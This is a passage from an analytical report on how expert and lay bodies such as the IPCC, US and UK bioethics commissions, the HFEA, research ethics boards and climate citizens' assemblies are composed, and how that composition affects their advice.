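Some authors have ties to interested parties. The IPCC also looks for experts with a background in "stakeholder and user groups", and InterAcademy Partnership's *IPCC Nominations April 2025* (2025) mentions urban planners and representatives of civil society organisations. About 6% of the last mitigation report's authors worked in the private sector, including at the oil companies Saudi Aramco and Chevron. They sit as experts, as did the union and chemical-company employees on the 1983 risk assessment committee.

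### The seventh assessment and earlier ones

For the seventh assessment, the IPCC (2025) appointed 664 authors and review editors from 3,771 nominees. *IPCC's seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* (Tandon, 2025) found that 42% of these experts work at institutions in the global south, a record for a full assessment. By citizenship, they are split evenly between north and south. Women make up 46%. The UK has the most authors, with 59, followed by the US with 55, Australia with 34, Germany with 32 and China with 29.

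| | First assessment (1990) | Sixth assessment (2021–23) | Seventh assessment (in progress) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At institutions in the global south | 11% | 38% | 42% |
| From developing countries or economies in transition (IPCC's count) | no figure | 44% | 51% |
| Women | 8% | 33% | 46% |
| At US institutions | almost 30% | about 10% | 8% |

The first row probably understates the latest rise, because Tandon counted Japan as part of the global south in the earlier analysis but not in the later one. The figure for women in the sixth assessment is also uncertain. IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026) put it at 44%, but the IPCC's own announcement of the new authors gave 33%, and other sources support the lower number.

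The share of IPCC authors from developing and transition countries rose between the last two assessments mainly because the number from developed countries fell. On the IPCC's count, developed countries went from about 404 authors to 323, while developing and transition countries went from about 317 to 341. Part of the fall was in the number of American authors. In early 2025 the Trump administration pulled out of an IPCC planning meeting and reportedly told federal climate scientists to stop their IPCC work. The US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, had eight authors in the sixth assessment and has one in the seventh, who was due to retire in April 2025.

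Counting authors by institution can also give a different result from counting them by citizenship. Yamina Saheb, an energy analyst born in Algeria who lives and works in Paris, first applied through France, where officials warned that competition was extremely tough. On their advice, Saheb applied through Algeria instead and became an author. Saheb counts as Algerian by citizenship and French by institution. Such an author may well bring knowledge of both countries, but a table of nationalities doesn't show how much of an author's training, funding and reading comes from the north.

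### Who writes and who leads

*The Order of Scientific Assessment* (Hughes, 2024) uses interviews and earlier surveys to examine what happens once the teams meet. Chapters generally have one leader from a developed country and one from a developing country or an economy in transition. In all of Hughes's interviews, the developed-country leader ran the process. Many of the interviews date from 2010 and 2011, so they describe the teams of that time better than today's.

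Lead authors can also ask other experts for text, graphs or data. These contributing authors tend to be the lead authors' colleagues or members of their academic networks. In the first four assessments, 90% of them came from industrialised countries. The usual diversity figures exclude contributing authors, so a chapter team can be balanced by those figures and still get much of its outside help from the same few places.

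The IPCC works in English, so less fluent speakers find it hard to follow or interrupt a heated discussion. Debra Roberts, a South African co-chair of Working Group II for the sixth assessment, told Tandon that in some cultures it is also inappropriate to dominate a conversation, so authors from those cultures do not compete to speak.

Authors also need to read thousands of papers, many of them behind paywalls. Rich universities pay for their researchers' access, but authors elsewhere may have to ask teammates to send articles one at a time. Working Group I persuaded several publishers to give its authors free access for the fourth assessment, but Working Group III could not offer the same for the fifth. A shared library was meant to solve the problem for the sixth, but authors still had trouble using it.

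Money and staff also matter. The IPCC covers travel costs for authors from developing countries but does not pay them for their time. Many authors from developed countries, especially chapter leaders, have institutional support, which may include a research assistant. This help gives chapter leaders more time to edit, and so more influence over the chapter. Some authors from developing countries have dropped out as their workload grew. When the pandemic moved meetings online, poor internet connections kept some from taking part at all.

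Tandon summarises a survey by an IPCC task group on gender, which received replies from 533 of 1,520 contributors. Only 65% agreed that people from developing countries could contribute fully. Among women, 39% said others had ignored them because of their gender, compared with 5% of men. People with a grievance may have been more likely to reply, so the true rates could be lower, but the gap between men and women is hard to explain that way.

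These obstacles reduce the benefit of choosing a balanced team. Valérie Masson-Delmotte, a co-chair of Working Group I for the sixth assessment, argues that a diverse team makes an assessment sharper because it knows the research from more regions and is less prone to groupthink. But Saheb says that the reports cite almost nothing in languages other than English, although the rules allow it. An author who knows the Portuguese-language research on Amazon rainfall adds little if none of it gets into the chapter. The experiments on group decisions showed a similar problem, in that groups easily overlook information that only one member has.

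### Did balance cost quality?

Some IPCC authors think that selecting for balance has weakened the expertise of author teams. In a 2010 survey quoted by Hughes, one chapter leader complained of "politically correct appointments" and said that half the lead authors on a chapter of the fourth assessment were not competent. An author from a developing country said that the team was welcoming, but that its developing-country members, including the respondent, were out of their depth. A respondent to a later survey argued that universities should correct the imbalance and the IPCC should select for excellence.

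Hughes reads such comments differently. Selectors judge excellence largely by publications, citations and institution, which all depend on money, English and access to journals. A scientist with a thin publication record may therefore be more able than the record suggests, and one who contributes little to a chapter may lack an assistant or a library rather than ability. In another survey, an African woman said that she was qualified, confident and fluent in English, but that nobody ever listened to her.

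Both accounts could be true of different people. Even if Hughes's explanation is right, the problem for the chapter remains, because an author who cannot get the papers cannot assess them. If authors lack ability, the IPCC should select them differently, but if they lack support, it should pay for assistants and journals.

With more than five nominees for each place, a bureau can often choose between several qualified people, which suggests that it can balance authorship without losing much expertise. The choice is much narrower where few governments nominate anyone. In a survey about the fourth assessment, half of the developing and transition countries that replied had nominated nobody, whereas more than 90% of developed countries had made nominations. Only 38 of 194 member countries replied, and they were probably the more engaged ones.

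Nobody can directly measure how balance affects the accuracy of the reports, because the IPCC has never had a second team, chosen on publications alone, assess the same research. Comparing working groups does not help much. Hughes found that authors in Working Group I, which has long been the least diverse, could start on the substance quickly because they shared methods and habits, while Working Group II had to reconcile the terms and methods of several disciplines. But Working Group II also has harder material to assess, since the effects of warming on a farming district depend on much more than physics. Balance has created friction and some complaints about ability, but nobody has shown that it made the reports more or less accurate.

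### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's best-known mistake appeared in its fourth assessment, published in 2007. *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees* recounts that the assessment predicted the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years. The claim, in a regional chapter of the Working Group II report, came from a report by the conservation group WWF rather than from peer-reviewed research.

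After press coverage of this and other errors, the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC's procedures in 2010. Reviewers outside the author team had questioned the glacier passage before publication, but the council found that the chapter's authors had not dealt adequately with their comments, and the error remained. The IPCC had introduced review editors in 1999 to make sure that authors dealt properly with such comments.

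Review procedure was therefore mainly to blame, and most of the reforms addressed it. IPCC's *Review of Principles* (2026) lists changes to how authors prepare reports and express uncertainty, how the IPCC handles errors, and how it is governed. The IPCC (2011) decisions that followed the review included measures on the quality of reviewing and anonymous expert review.

Membership may have played a smaller part. The IPCC's rules now call for regional chapters to include experts from the region, as well as experts from elsewhere when they can make an essential contribution. A glacier specialist on the team might have caught the mistake in the first draft. That possibility supports covering the relevant disciplines, but it is little evidence that geographical balance caused the error.

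### Governments approve the summaries

The IPCC represents many countries by choosing authors from them. It also has governments approve its summaries for policymakers, the short documents that most officials and journalists read. Government delegates must agree on the wording of each summary line by line, and chapter authors advise them on whether each change is consistent with the full report. Governments accept the full reports, which can run to thousands of pages, without discussing each line.

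The IPCC (2024) describes this as a dialogue between the scientists who write a report and the governments that will use it. De Pryck adds in *Governmental Approval* that it gives governments a sense of ownership of the text. A government that has agreed to a sentence cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of foreign scientists.

Delegates sometimes object to problems the experts should have noticed. An economics chapter in the second assessment, in 1995, valued a human life at $1.5 million in rich countries and $150,000 in developing ones. Economists can defend such figures as estimates of what people are able to pay to reduce a risk, but using them to total the damage from climate change is a value judgment. Developing countries objected, and approval of the report stalled. Hughes notes that better oversight of how the authors answered review comments could have prevented the dispute.

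Katharine Mach and colleagues conducted the most systematic study of how approval changes the text, examining eight summaries from the assessments completed in 2007 and 2014. Most became longer and clearer and gained examples during government review, according to Inside Climate News' *Do IPCC Reports Communicate Effectively?* A few, though, lost large pieces of highly political material. Carnegie Science reported that revisions before the final session mostly concerned clarity and scientific rigour, while delegates at the session concentrated on examples and policy relevance.

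Averages like these can hide the most important changes, because deleting one paragraph may have more political effect than a hundred clarifications. *Politics of Approval*, another chapter by Hughes, describes a 2014 struggle over how the mitigation summary should group countries, which affects who seems responsible for emissions. EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC* summary reports that the US, China, Saudi Arabia and other large emitters and fuel producers weakened the message of the 2023 synthesis. Its account is based on the only media outlet allowed in the room.

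Governments' objections do not always succeed. In 2013, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed references to cumulative emissions, the basis of the "carbon budget", which is the total amount of carbon dioxide that humanity can emit before passing a given temperature. *Changing climate change* reports that the IPCC authors had expected resistance and prepared for it. The carbon budget was approved, reportedly as the last part of the summary.

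### Authors and their home governments

The two kinds of representation may interact. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) examined 3,646 government comments on the draft of the 2022 mitigation summary. For each comment, they checked whether the chapter authors responsible for that part of the text worked in the country that sent it. IPCC authors acted on 31% of all the comments.

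IPCC author teams accepted a government's comments more often when academics from that country were on the team. After adjusting for differences between countries and between parts of the text, Crippa and Bayer estimate that the chance of acceptance rose from 43% when a team had no such academics to 63% when they made up about a third of it. Crippa and Bayer found no clear effect for authors who worked in ministries or companies, so direct orders from governments are an unlikely explanation. They think academics favour their home governments because governments influence research funding and prestigious appointments.

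Another explanation is that the comments were better. A country with leading researchers on a topic such as energy demand can ask them or their colleagues to help with its comments on it. Crippa and Bayer account for some countries writing better comments in general, but this does not remove an advantage on particular topics. They also checked the comments' length, readability and vocabulary, none of which measures whether a comment is right.

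Crippa and Bayer's own experiment gives some reason for caution. They showed IPCC authors invented draft statements with comments, which they randomly attributed to the author's home government or another one. The 167 authors in the analysis were no more likely to accept comments attributed to their own government. Crippa and Bayer argue that the experiment was too small to detect an effect of the likely size, and that in practice IPCC authors decide in teams, where nobody can trace a choice to one person.

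The IPCC regulates no industry, so capture in the usual sense does not apply to it. The comparable danger is that governments distort its conclusions. Governments can change the summaries openly, and countries with many authors may also have a less visible advantage. The last mitigation report had 23 authors from the US and 19 from the UK. Spreading authorship more widely would share any such advantage among more governments, but it would not make the authors independent of them.

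### Inclusion against speed

In February 2025 governments met in Hangzhou, China, to decide when the seventh assessment should appear. The EU, Japan and others wanted the main reports in time for the 2028 "global stocktake", the five-yearly review of progress under the Paris climate agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *Frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock*, China, India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia wanted longer, arguing that developing countries needed more time to review and approve the reports.

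A shorter IPCC schedule is harder on governments with small climate teams, where the same experts may have to help write a report and then review it. It also leaves researchers in poorer countries less time to publish work that the assessment can use. Mohite (2025), in *Between urgency and inclusion*, quotes India's view that "haste leads to shoddy work". On this argument, a faster report would be less inclusive and less accurate.

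But countries in the global south did not all agree. Small island states, which rising seas threaten most directly, wanted the reports to be both inclusive and on time. Youba Sokona, a former IPCC vice-chair from Mali, urged a faster schedule. Delay can also suit a government that would prefer the stocktake to go ahead without new findings, and such a government would give the same reasons as one that really is short of staff.

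The Hangzhou meeting ran more than 30 hours over and still did not settle the timeline. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) records that delegates agreed on the outlines of the three reports, which allowed author nominations to begin. In Lima in October 2025, the IPCC agreed on a workplan for 2026. The IPCC works by consensus among 195 member states, so the delay came from how governments decide. A diverse group of authors working to a fixed deadline need not be as slow.

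### Acceptance across countries

Bert Bolin, the IPCC's first chair, gave the classic argument for broad authorship. Many countries, especially developing ones, did not trust assessments in which their own scientists and policymakers had taken no part, so an assessment needed worldwide participation to be credible worldwide. This argument is about whether people believe an assessment is legitimate, and it could hold even if the additional authors did not change the text.

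The record is consistent with Bolin's claim. Governments with sharply opposed interests have approved summaries by consensus in every assessment, and they use the reports in climate negotiations. But either broad authorship or government approval could explain this acceptance, and the IPCC has used both together. A delegation may accept a summary because scientists from its country helped to write the report, or because it had the chance to change sentences it disliked. Testing the claim would require comparing how much governments trusted reports that differed only in who wrote them.

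National representation has not been enough to secure a government's support. The US had 74 authors in the sixth assessment, more than any other country, but its government withdrew from planning the seventh.

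## Mixing professions and lay members: national bioethics commissions

Unlike the IPCC, which mixes experts from different countries, national bioethics commissions mix professions. Their subjects include experiments on people and research on embryos, so their members include scientists, doctors, lawyers, philosophers, theologians and sometimes lay people. The American and British bodies differ in who chooses the members and how long they serve, and these rules seem to have affected the advice at least as much as the mix of professions did.

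### The first American commission

In 1972 a whistleblower revealed that the US Public Health Service had spent 40 years observing untreated syphilis in poor Black men in Alabama. Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974, which created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research. Its 11 members had to be distinguished in fields ranging from medicine and law to theology and public affairs. The law required that "five (and not more than five)" have done research on human subjects, which guaranteed researchers a large share of the seats but not a majority.

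The Institute of Medicine's *Past Commissions and Advisory Boards* (1995) lists the members of the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects as five scientists, three lawyers, two ethicists and one social worker, Dorothy Height, who was also president of the National Council of Negro Women. The commission was multidisciplinary but hardly a lay body.

The legal scholar George Annas complained that the five researchers would dominate as a bloc. Capron (2017), in *Building the Next Bioethics Commission*, argues that the commission did not follow the professional orthodoxy of the time, such as the belief that doctors know best what patients should do. But the commission agreed with Congress that local review boards should oversee research projects, and researchers typically hold most of the seats on those boards.

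The commission's first task was among its hardest. Congress had halted federally funded research on fetuses until the commission gave its advice, and allowed it four months. Members disagreed deeply about abortion. The chair, Kenneth Ryan, was head of obstetrics at Harvard, while the law professor David Louisell strongly opposed abortion. According to *Bioethics Commissions* (Gray, 1995), members met for two days a month and had dinner together on the first evening. They heard witnesses, commissioned papers and often went through drafts line by line. Members who still disagreed could publish a dissent. Gray thinks they cared more about finding recommendations they could all accept than about agreeing on a rigorous argument for them, which probably made it easier for people with opposed moral views to sign the same report.

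The law also made the commission's advice hard to ignore. The health secretary had to publish each recommendation within 60 days, and then had 180 days to accept it or publish reasons for refusing. The National Academies' *Conclusions and Recommendations* suggests that the commission might not have succeeded without this duty. Its recommendations became the basis of the federal rules on research with human subjects, but that influence can't be attributed to its mixed membership alone.

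### Which reports had an effect

Gray compared the commission with its successor, the President's Commission, which sat from 1980 to 1983. Each issued ten main reports, and Gray counted how often courts, regulators and journals cited them. Gray also surveyed former members and staff, but only 12 people from the first commission and 14 from the second replied. The respondents were judging their own work, and Gray had worked for both commissions.

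Respondents from the National Commission rated four of its reports as clear successes. Three were about fetal research, research on children, and the local review boards. The fourth, the Belmont Report, set out three principles for research on people: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Three other reports, on freedom of information, government health services and the future effects of biomedical technology, had almost no effect. One former staff member said they "sank like a rock". None of the members had particular expertise or interest in these topics. Even a commission with five or six professions can lack expertise in a subject it reports on.

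Respondents also said what had helped or harmed each report. The table adds up their answers across all ten reports from each commission.

| | National Commission | President's Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions of membership as a major help | 31 | 14 |
| Mentions of membership as harmful | 13 | 27 |
| Mentions of staff as a major help | 44 | 56 |

Members of the first commission were much more likely to reply than members of the second, which may explain part of the difference. Influence is also a poor measure of quality. The President's Commission report on the definition of death led most states to change their laws, but several of the commission's staff thought the reasoning was weak.

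### Replacing the members halfway through

By law, the President's Commission was to have a membership as mixed as the first commission's, with three researchers, three people from medicine or health care, and five members from other fields. Its chair, Morris Abram, was a lawyer who had received experimental treatment for a life-threatening disease. Gray describes him as essentially an informed layperson on most of the commission's topics.

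Abram hired Capron, an expert on medical law and ethics, to direct the staff, and Capron recruited specialists whose credentials were probably stronger than the members' own. The staff developed ideas and tried to persuade the commission to adopt them. This let a largely lay chair lead a technically strong body, but it gave the staff, and especially their director, considerable influence. Some former staff complained that Capron had suppressed their disagreements about the definition of death.

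Members served fixed, staggered terms, and 21 people held the 11 seats over the commission's life. In 1982 President Reagan filled eight of the seats, five of them with physicians. Those who left included the sociologist Renée Fox, the economist Anne Scitovsky and the ethicist Albert Jonsen. Gray says the new members had stronger political than substantive qualifications, and several respondents blamed them for weakening the report on access to health care. The law's list of professions did not prevent the change, because an administration can find a doctor or theologian with almost any political outlook.

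The commission nevertheless published its most successful report, on when patients may refuse life-sustaining treatment, in 1983, after the new members had joined. Gray found 36 citations of it in court cases, three of them in the US Supreme Court. Capron recalls that some commissioners at first thought it was always wrong for a doctor to withdraw such treatment but changed their minds as they studied the subject. Capron sees some benefit in turnover, because a draft that persuades new members may also persuade the public. Gray thinks a commission struggling to agree on questions of value should keep the same members throughout.

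### Similar members, similar topics

Later presidents created commissions themselves and chose all the members.

| Body | Members chosen by | Main approach |
|---|---|---|
| National Commission (1974–78) | Health secretary | Agreed rules for research |
| President's Commission (1980–83) | Carter, then Reagan | Agreed advice on many medical topics |
| National Bioethics Advisory Commission (1996–2001) | Clinton | Agreed policy advice and public engagement |
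| President's Council on Bioethics (2001–09) | George W. Bush | Setting out competing moral arguments |
| Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues (2010–16) | Obama | Public education and deliberation |

Schwartz (2017) argues in *A Broader Bioethics* that these commissions were more alike than their reputations suggest. They generally had 12 to 15 members from a wide range of professions, and people who considered themselves mainly bioethicists were always in the minority. They also repeatedly addressed research on human subjects and new biotechnologies, especially those affecting the beginning or end of life. All six of the Clinton commission's reports, for example, were about cloning, stem cells or the rules for research.

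Schwartz finds almost nothing in the commissions' work, particularly since the mid-1990s, on the cost or quality of health care, mental health, disability or unequal treatment. One reason is that presidents often set the first questions: cloning for Clinton's commission, stem cells for Bush's and synthetic biology for Obama's. But most commissions could also choose their own topics and seldom chose very different ones, so their mixed membership did not produce a broad agenda. Adding an economist or a sociologist helps only if the body takes up a question that person can answer.

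Presidents could also ignore the answers. *What's the Use?* (Brian and Cook‐Deegan, 2017) describes how Clinton treated a 1994 National Institutes of Health panel on embryo research. Within hours of the panel's report, he rejected its most controversial proposal, to allow scientists to create embryos for research, but he later adopted many of the others. The panel helped him politically even where he rejected its advice, because it made his position look moderate.

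### The removal of Elizabeth Blackburn

The Bush council is the best-known test of whether a president can steer a body that looks broad by choosing its members. They included doctors, scientists, lawyers, philosophers and political scientists. In 2003 the bioethicist Arthur Caplan argued in *Free the National Bioethics Commission* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the White House had carefully chosen the chair, staff director and members to reflect the president's opposition to abortion. He added that Bush had settled his policies on stem cells and cloning without waiting for the council's advice.

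The council's first report, in 2002, only partly supports this charge. Bush wanted to ban all human cloning, including the cloning of embryos for medical research. All 17 members who took a position opposed cloning to produce children. On cloning for research, ten supported a four-year moratorium and seven wanted to allow it under regulation. The majority's position was closer to the president's, but it did not recommend the permanent ban he wanted.

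In February 2004 the White House declined to reappoint two of the seven, the cell biologist Elizabeth Blackburn and the ethicist William May. It named three new members: the neurosurgeon Benjamin Carson and the political scientists Diana Schaub and Peter Lawler. Blackburn, who later won a Nobel Prize, said the council was losing independent scientific voices. She and another member, the geneticist Janet Rowley, also published a criticism of two council reports that they believed had not presented the science fully.

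Leon Kass, the council's chair, denied that politics had determined the appointments. He said that the council was more diverse in its opinions than any earlier commission, that nobody knew how the new members would vote on future topics, and that the council was turning from embryo research toward subjects such as neuroscience. Critics replied that Schaub had already condemned research that destroys embryos. Capron's list of the council's publications gives some support to Kass's point about topics. Of the five published from 2005 onward, one was about stem cells, and the others covered subjects such as care for old people and the definition of death.

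Kass also rejected the idea that a commission should try to agree. The council aimed to explain competing moral positions, and its cloning report gave the minority's case as well as the majority's. Brian and Cook-Deegan credit it with showing the value of this approach. Publishing both sides limits the damage from a biased majority, since readers can judge the arguments for themselves. It protects less well against a factual gap, because an argument that needs a cell biologist may never get into the report if the council has lost the one who would have made it.

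The case shows that a president can change a council's balance of opinion while keeping its membership formally broad. Nobody has shown that the removal changed a particular recommendation, and supporters of a moratorium already had a majority. Caplan proposed letting the president and Congress choose only a minority of members, with bodies such as the National Academies choosing the rest. That would weaken the president's control but give more power to the scientific establishment, which has its own interests in research policy.

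### Warnock and the 14-day limit

Britain also began with a temporary committee. After Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in 1978, the government had to decide what doctors and scientists could do with embryos outside the body. In 1982 it asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry. Its 16 members included doctors, a theologian, a lawyer, people from social work and the developmental biologist Anne McLaren.

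The committee's 1984 report recommended allowing scientists to study human embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation, under licence. At about 15 days, a line of cells called the primitive streak appears and marks where the body will form. Before then an embryo can still split into twins, so some members thought it was not yet a single individual. McLaren could explain this biology to the others, but it didn't settle the moral question. Someone who believes that an embryo has full human rights from fertilisation will find any later limit arbitrary. Warnock wanted a fixed number partly because it would be clear to the public and easy to enforce.

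Three members opposed any research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos specially for research, so the committee supported that practice by only nine to seven. In 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of a bill to ban embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Scientists and patients' groups then campaigned hard, and researchers showed that they could test embryos for inherited diseases. In 1990 the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit the research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act made the 14-day limit law. The committee supplied a compromise that a majority could eventually accept, but it was not the only reason opinion changed.

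### A regulator with a lay majority

The 1990 Act also created a permanent regulator, the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility clinics and embryo research. Montgomery's *Rights, Restraints and Pragmatism* called the Act the first attempt in English law at a comprehensive framework for making medical science "democratically accountable".

Its rules on membership are unusually strict. Under Schedule 1 to the Act, the chair and deputy chair cannot be people who are or have been doctors, who have worked with eggs, sperm or embryos outside the body, or who have been directly involved in commissioning or funding research on them. Of the other members, "at least one-third but fewer than half" must come from these three groups, including at least one doctor and at least one person who has worked with eggs, sperm or embryos. The Act therefore guarantees the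 board some expertise but keeps the experts in a minority.

Absences could still give the professionals a majority at a meeting, since only a third of the members need to attend. HFEA's *Standing orders* (2026) therefore allow the chair to stop a vote if most of the members making up the quorum are not lay, and the chair's decision is final.

"Lay" here means anyone outside the three restricted groups, so a lawyer, an accountant or a sociologist who studies fertility treatment can qualify. The rule excludes people with a professional stake in the work more reliably than it excludes specialists, so it is better suited to preventing capture than to making the board resemble the public.

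The board relies on a Scientific and Clinical Advances Advisory Committee for technical advice. The committee meets three times a year and includes board members and outside advisers, whom the HFEA recruits through open competition. According to an HFEA membership list (2025), a professor of reproductive medicine chairs the committee, an embryologist is deputy chair, and other members specialise in clinical genetics, pathology and the sociology of reproduction. One of the board members on the committee has ties to two private fertility companies, Create Fertility and abc IVF. Members must declare an interest in any licence and normally take no part in the decision, but people who know the newest treatments often work for the clinics that sell them.

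The HFEA's handling of mitochondrial donation shows how the system can keep factual questions separate from value questions. In this technique, doctors use part of a donor's egg to prevent a mother from passing on faulty mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. A panel of scientists reviewed its safety and effectiveness four times between 2011 and 2016, while the HFEA separately consulted the public about whether it was acceptable. Parliament legalised the technique in 2015, and the HFEA's board approved its cautious use the next year. By July 2025, doctors in Newcastle had reported eight births, though it will take many years to learn how healthy the children remain.

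The HFEA has done less well at some routine work. In 2015 a senior judge, James Munby, examined cases in which fertility clinics had mishandled the forms that make a patient's partner a legal parent. An HFEA audit had found problems with records at 51 of 109 clinics. Munby called the picture "alarming and shocking". Checking paperwork is a job for inspectors, and the board's lay majority had evidently not ensured that anyone did it.

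Nobody has compared the HFEA with an otherwise similar regulator controlled by professionals, so its record is weak evidence about the effect of its lay majority. The HFEA also shares a weakness with the American commissions, because the health secretary appoints every member, for renewable terms of up to three years, and the Act restricts members' professions but not their opinions.

### National ethics committees elsewhere

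National bioethics committees commonly mix professions. Köhler, Reis and Saxena (2020), in *A survey of national ethics and bioethics committees*, received answers from 87 of the 146 committees they contacted, in 84 countries. A typical committee had 15 members, six of them women. Of the 87 committees, 85 included someone from medicine, 72 a philosopher or bioethicist, and 67 a lawyer. The published results give no comparable figure for lay members.

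In the same survey, most committees (77) received expert technical advice, but only 29 held public consultations. Governments appointed the members of 61 committees, and only 35 committees had no concerns about their independence. Nearly a quarter had made no ethics recommendations to their governments in 2017. Only 12 of the 77 committees that answered a question about staffing had as many staff as they needed. A committee with an excellent mix of professions may still achieve little if nobody is available to write its reports.

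Koporc and colleagues (2026), in *Roles and functioning of the European Union National Ethics Councils*, studied 26 councils in 23 EU countries. Most had between ten and 20 members, with a range of four to 88. Ten councils reserved seats, depending on the country, for lay people, political parties, professional associations, disability groups or religious bodies. Laws or other formal rules protected the independence of 20 councils, and 22 did not have to consult the government before giving an opinion. Only seven had restrictions on members holding political office.

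Money was short in Europe too. Five councils had no budget, and two of those had no other support. The average council had the equivalent of four full-time staff. In a separate questionnaire, only 13 of 43 members and staff agreed that their council had enough money.

Their answers about influence were more positive. Thirty-five of the 43 said that decision-makers took their council's opinions into account when relevant, and 40 thought their members had the expertise to do high-quality work. But people who serve on a committee have a reason to think well of it. Koporc and colleagues did not survey the decision-makers, or test whether councils with lay or reserved seats had more influence than others.

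### Do lay members speak?

Research ethics committees, which review studies on human subjects before they begin, give a closer view of how lay members work, because there are thousands of these committees and they repeatedly make the same kind of decision. In the United States, where they are called institutional review boards, each must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one with no other tie to the institution. The same person can fill both roles, so a hospital may have a single outsider on a board of doctors and researchers.

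Charles Lidz and colleagues recorded board meetings at leading American medical centres for a study published in 2012. Community members took a smaller part than their colleagues in most reviews. One reason was that a board usually asks one or two members to study each application closely and open the discussion, and the boards seldom chose community members for this. Community members were more active when the discussion turned to confidentiality, which requires less technical knowledge than the design of a drug trial.

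Interviews suggest that some lay members also defer. Sohini Sengupta and Bernard Lo interviewed non-scientist and outside members of American boards for a 2003 study. Most described their experience as positive, but some felt intimidated by the scientists or thought that colleagues did not take them seriously, and many wanted more training. When Robert Klitzman interviewed board chairs, staff and members for a 2012 study, many were unsure whom the community member was meant to represent. Several valued these members mainly for checking whether an ordinary patient could understand a consent form.

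Commenting on the consent form is useful, and specialists may do it badly because they no longer notice which words are difficult. But a lay member who comments only on the form leaves the scientists to decide whether the study is worth its risks, which is the value question that lay members were supposed to help answer. Lay members who speak less may still have influence, since one good question can change a decision, and researchers may write a clearer application because they know that a lay person will read it. The studies did not measure whether boards with more lay members made better decisions. They do suggest a simple change that a board could test, which is to assign each lay member some applications to present so that the discussion begins with that person's view.

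## How citizens' assemblies learn from experts

In a citizens' assembly, unlike a research ethics committee, only lay members vote, and experts take part only as advisers and witnesses. Experts can still shape the result, because someone has to teach the members about the subject and draft the options they vote on.

Researchers have followed three national climate assemblies especially closely.

| | Ireland (2017) | UK (2020) | France (2019–21) |
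|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 99 | 108 | 150 |
| Time on climate | Two weekends | Six weekends | Seven main sessions over nine months |
| Question | How the state can make Ireland a leader in tackling climate change | How the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 | How to cut emissions at least 40% by 2030 "in the spirit of social justice" |
| Main source of proposals | Expert witnesses | Expert advisers | Members, with expert help |
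| Result | 13 recommendations | 50 recommendations | 149 measures |

Demski, Cherry and colleagues (2025) compared the British and French assemblies in *Opening-up or closing-down climate deliberations*, after members of their team had observed both. They favour public participation, and one of them stepped in to facilitate a British session, so they are not neutral judges of assemblies in general, which makes their criticisms more persuasive.

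### The question and the draw

Whoever commissions an assembly normally writes its question. Six parliamentary committees commissioned the British climate assembly and tied its question to the legal target of net zero by 2050. Members could propose an earlier date only in the last session, and two such proposals failed. The members had heard no evidence for an earlier date, so their votes are a poor guide to what well-informed people would have chosen.

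In France, President Macron commissioned the assembly after the Yellow Vest protests, which began over a planned rise in the carbon tax. The government negotiated the assembly's question with a civil society group, and the final wording mentioned social justice. Demski and colleagues think this encouraged members to look beyond technical fixes. But the British members also made fairness one of their main principles, and their question didn't mention it. People can bring their own values to a narrow question more easily than they can supply evidence the organisers left out.

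Organisers then draw the members by stratified lot, typically by inviting people at random and using quotas to choose among those who accept. Quotas correct only for what the organisers measure. Someone willing to give up several weekends to discuss climate policy probably cares about it more than most people do, so the British organisers also balanced the group by attitude to climate change. The French organisers did not, and their members were more favourable to climate policies than the French public was.

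Members may also drop out. A Brussels jury on AI had 20 members, drawn from about 100 volunteers, but only 14 came to the first session, 12 to the second and nine to the third. In a group of nine, each person makes up 11% of the total, so quotas do little to keep it representative.

### Witnesses and facilitators

Organisers have a good deal of power through their choice of witnesses. In Ireland, six expert advisers selected most of the 15 witnesses. Nine witnesses were researchers, and the other six had practical experience, including a firefighter who had started a carbon-neutral fire station. The organisers also invited some witnesses whom members had suggested. The assembly had only two weekends for all of climate policy, so it heard few speakers on each part of the economy. The organisers had asked witnesses to present a range of options, but some argued for a favourite, such as a carbon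 tax or more public transport.

Facilitators lead the small-group discussions, keep time and draw out quiet members. They often also write down what the group has said, so they can influence which points are kept. The British assembly used trained facilitators and repeated its ground rules at every session. The French one left members largely to organise themselves. In the group on consumption, people chose their own tables and tended to sit with others of a similar age or from the same area, which reduced the range of views at each table. A few members' objections also seem to have been enough to remove the carbon tax from the programme, and it is unclear whether the rest agreed. Leaving members to organise themselves may therefore let the most confident ones take control.

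### Drafting and voting

The British expert advisers wrote most of the options in advance. For land travel, members ranked three scenarios, each of which included a date for banning new petrol cars and a figure for reducing car use. The votes split evenly between two scenarios, so the organisers merged them. The resulting recommendation was to ban sales of new petrol, diesel and hybrid cars by 2030–2035 and to cut car use by 2–5% per decade. The press reported it widely, but members had never voted on the ban and the cut separately. Someone who chose a scenario for its early ban also counted as a supporter of its figure for car use.

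Members said whether they agreed that each policy should be part of the plan, and they supported most of them. People tend to agree with a survey statement whatever its content, so some of this support may have come from the question format.

Demski and colleagues also found experts' words in passages of the final report that were supposed to give the members' own views. For example, one slide said that air quality "will also improve quickly", and the report presented this point, in nearly the same words, as a suggestion from members. Demski and colleagues give seven such examples but do not estimate how common they were. The assembly's official evaluators found that members discussed the experts' information only marginally in their small groups. Both findings could be right, since people may copy a list of advantages without discussing it.

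French members developed their proposals over several sessions. The 28 members of the consumption group began with broad themes, heard experts, drafted measures, ranked them, dropped some and added others. Lawyers then put the proposals into legal language, but the members decided whether to include the lawyers' text in their report. The working document marked which passages came from members, which from experts and which from facilitators. This safeguard takes little effort and would have exposed the copied slides in Britain.

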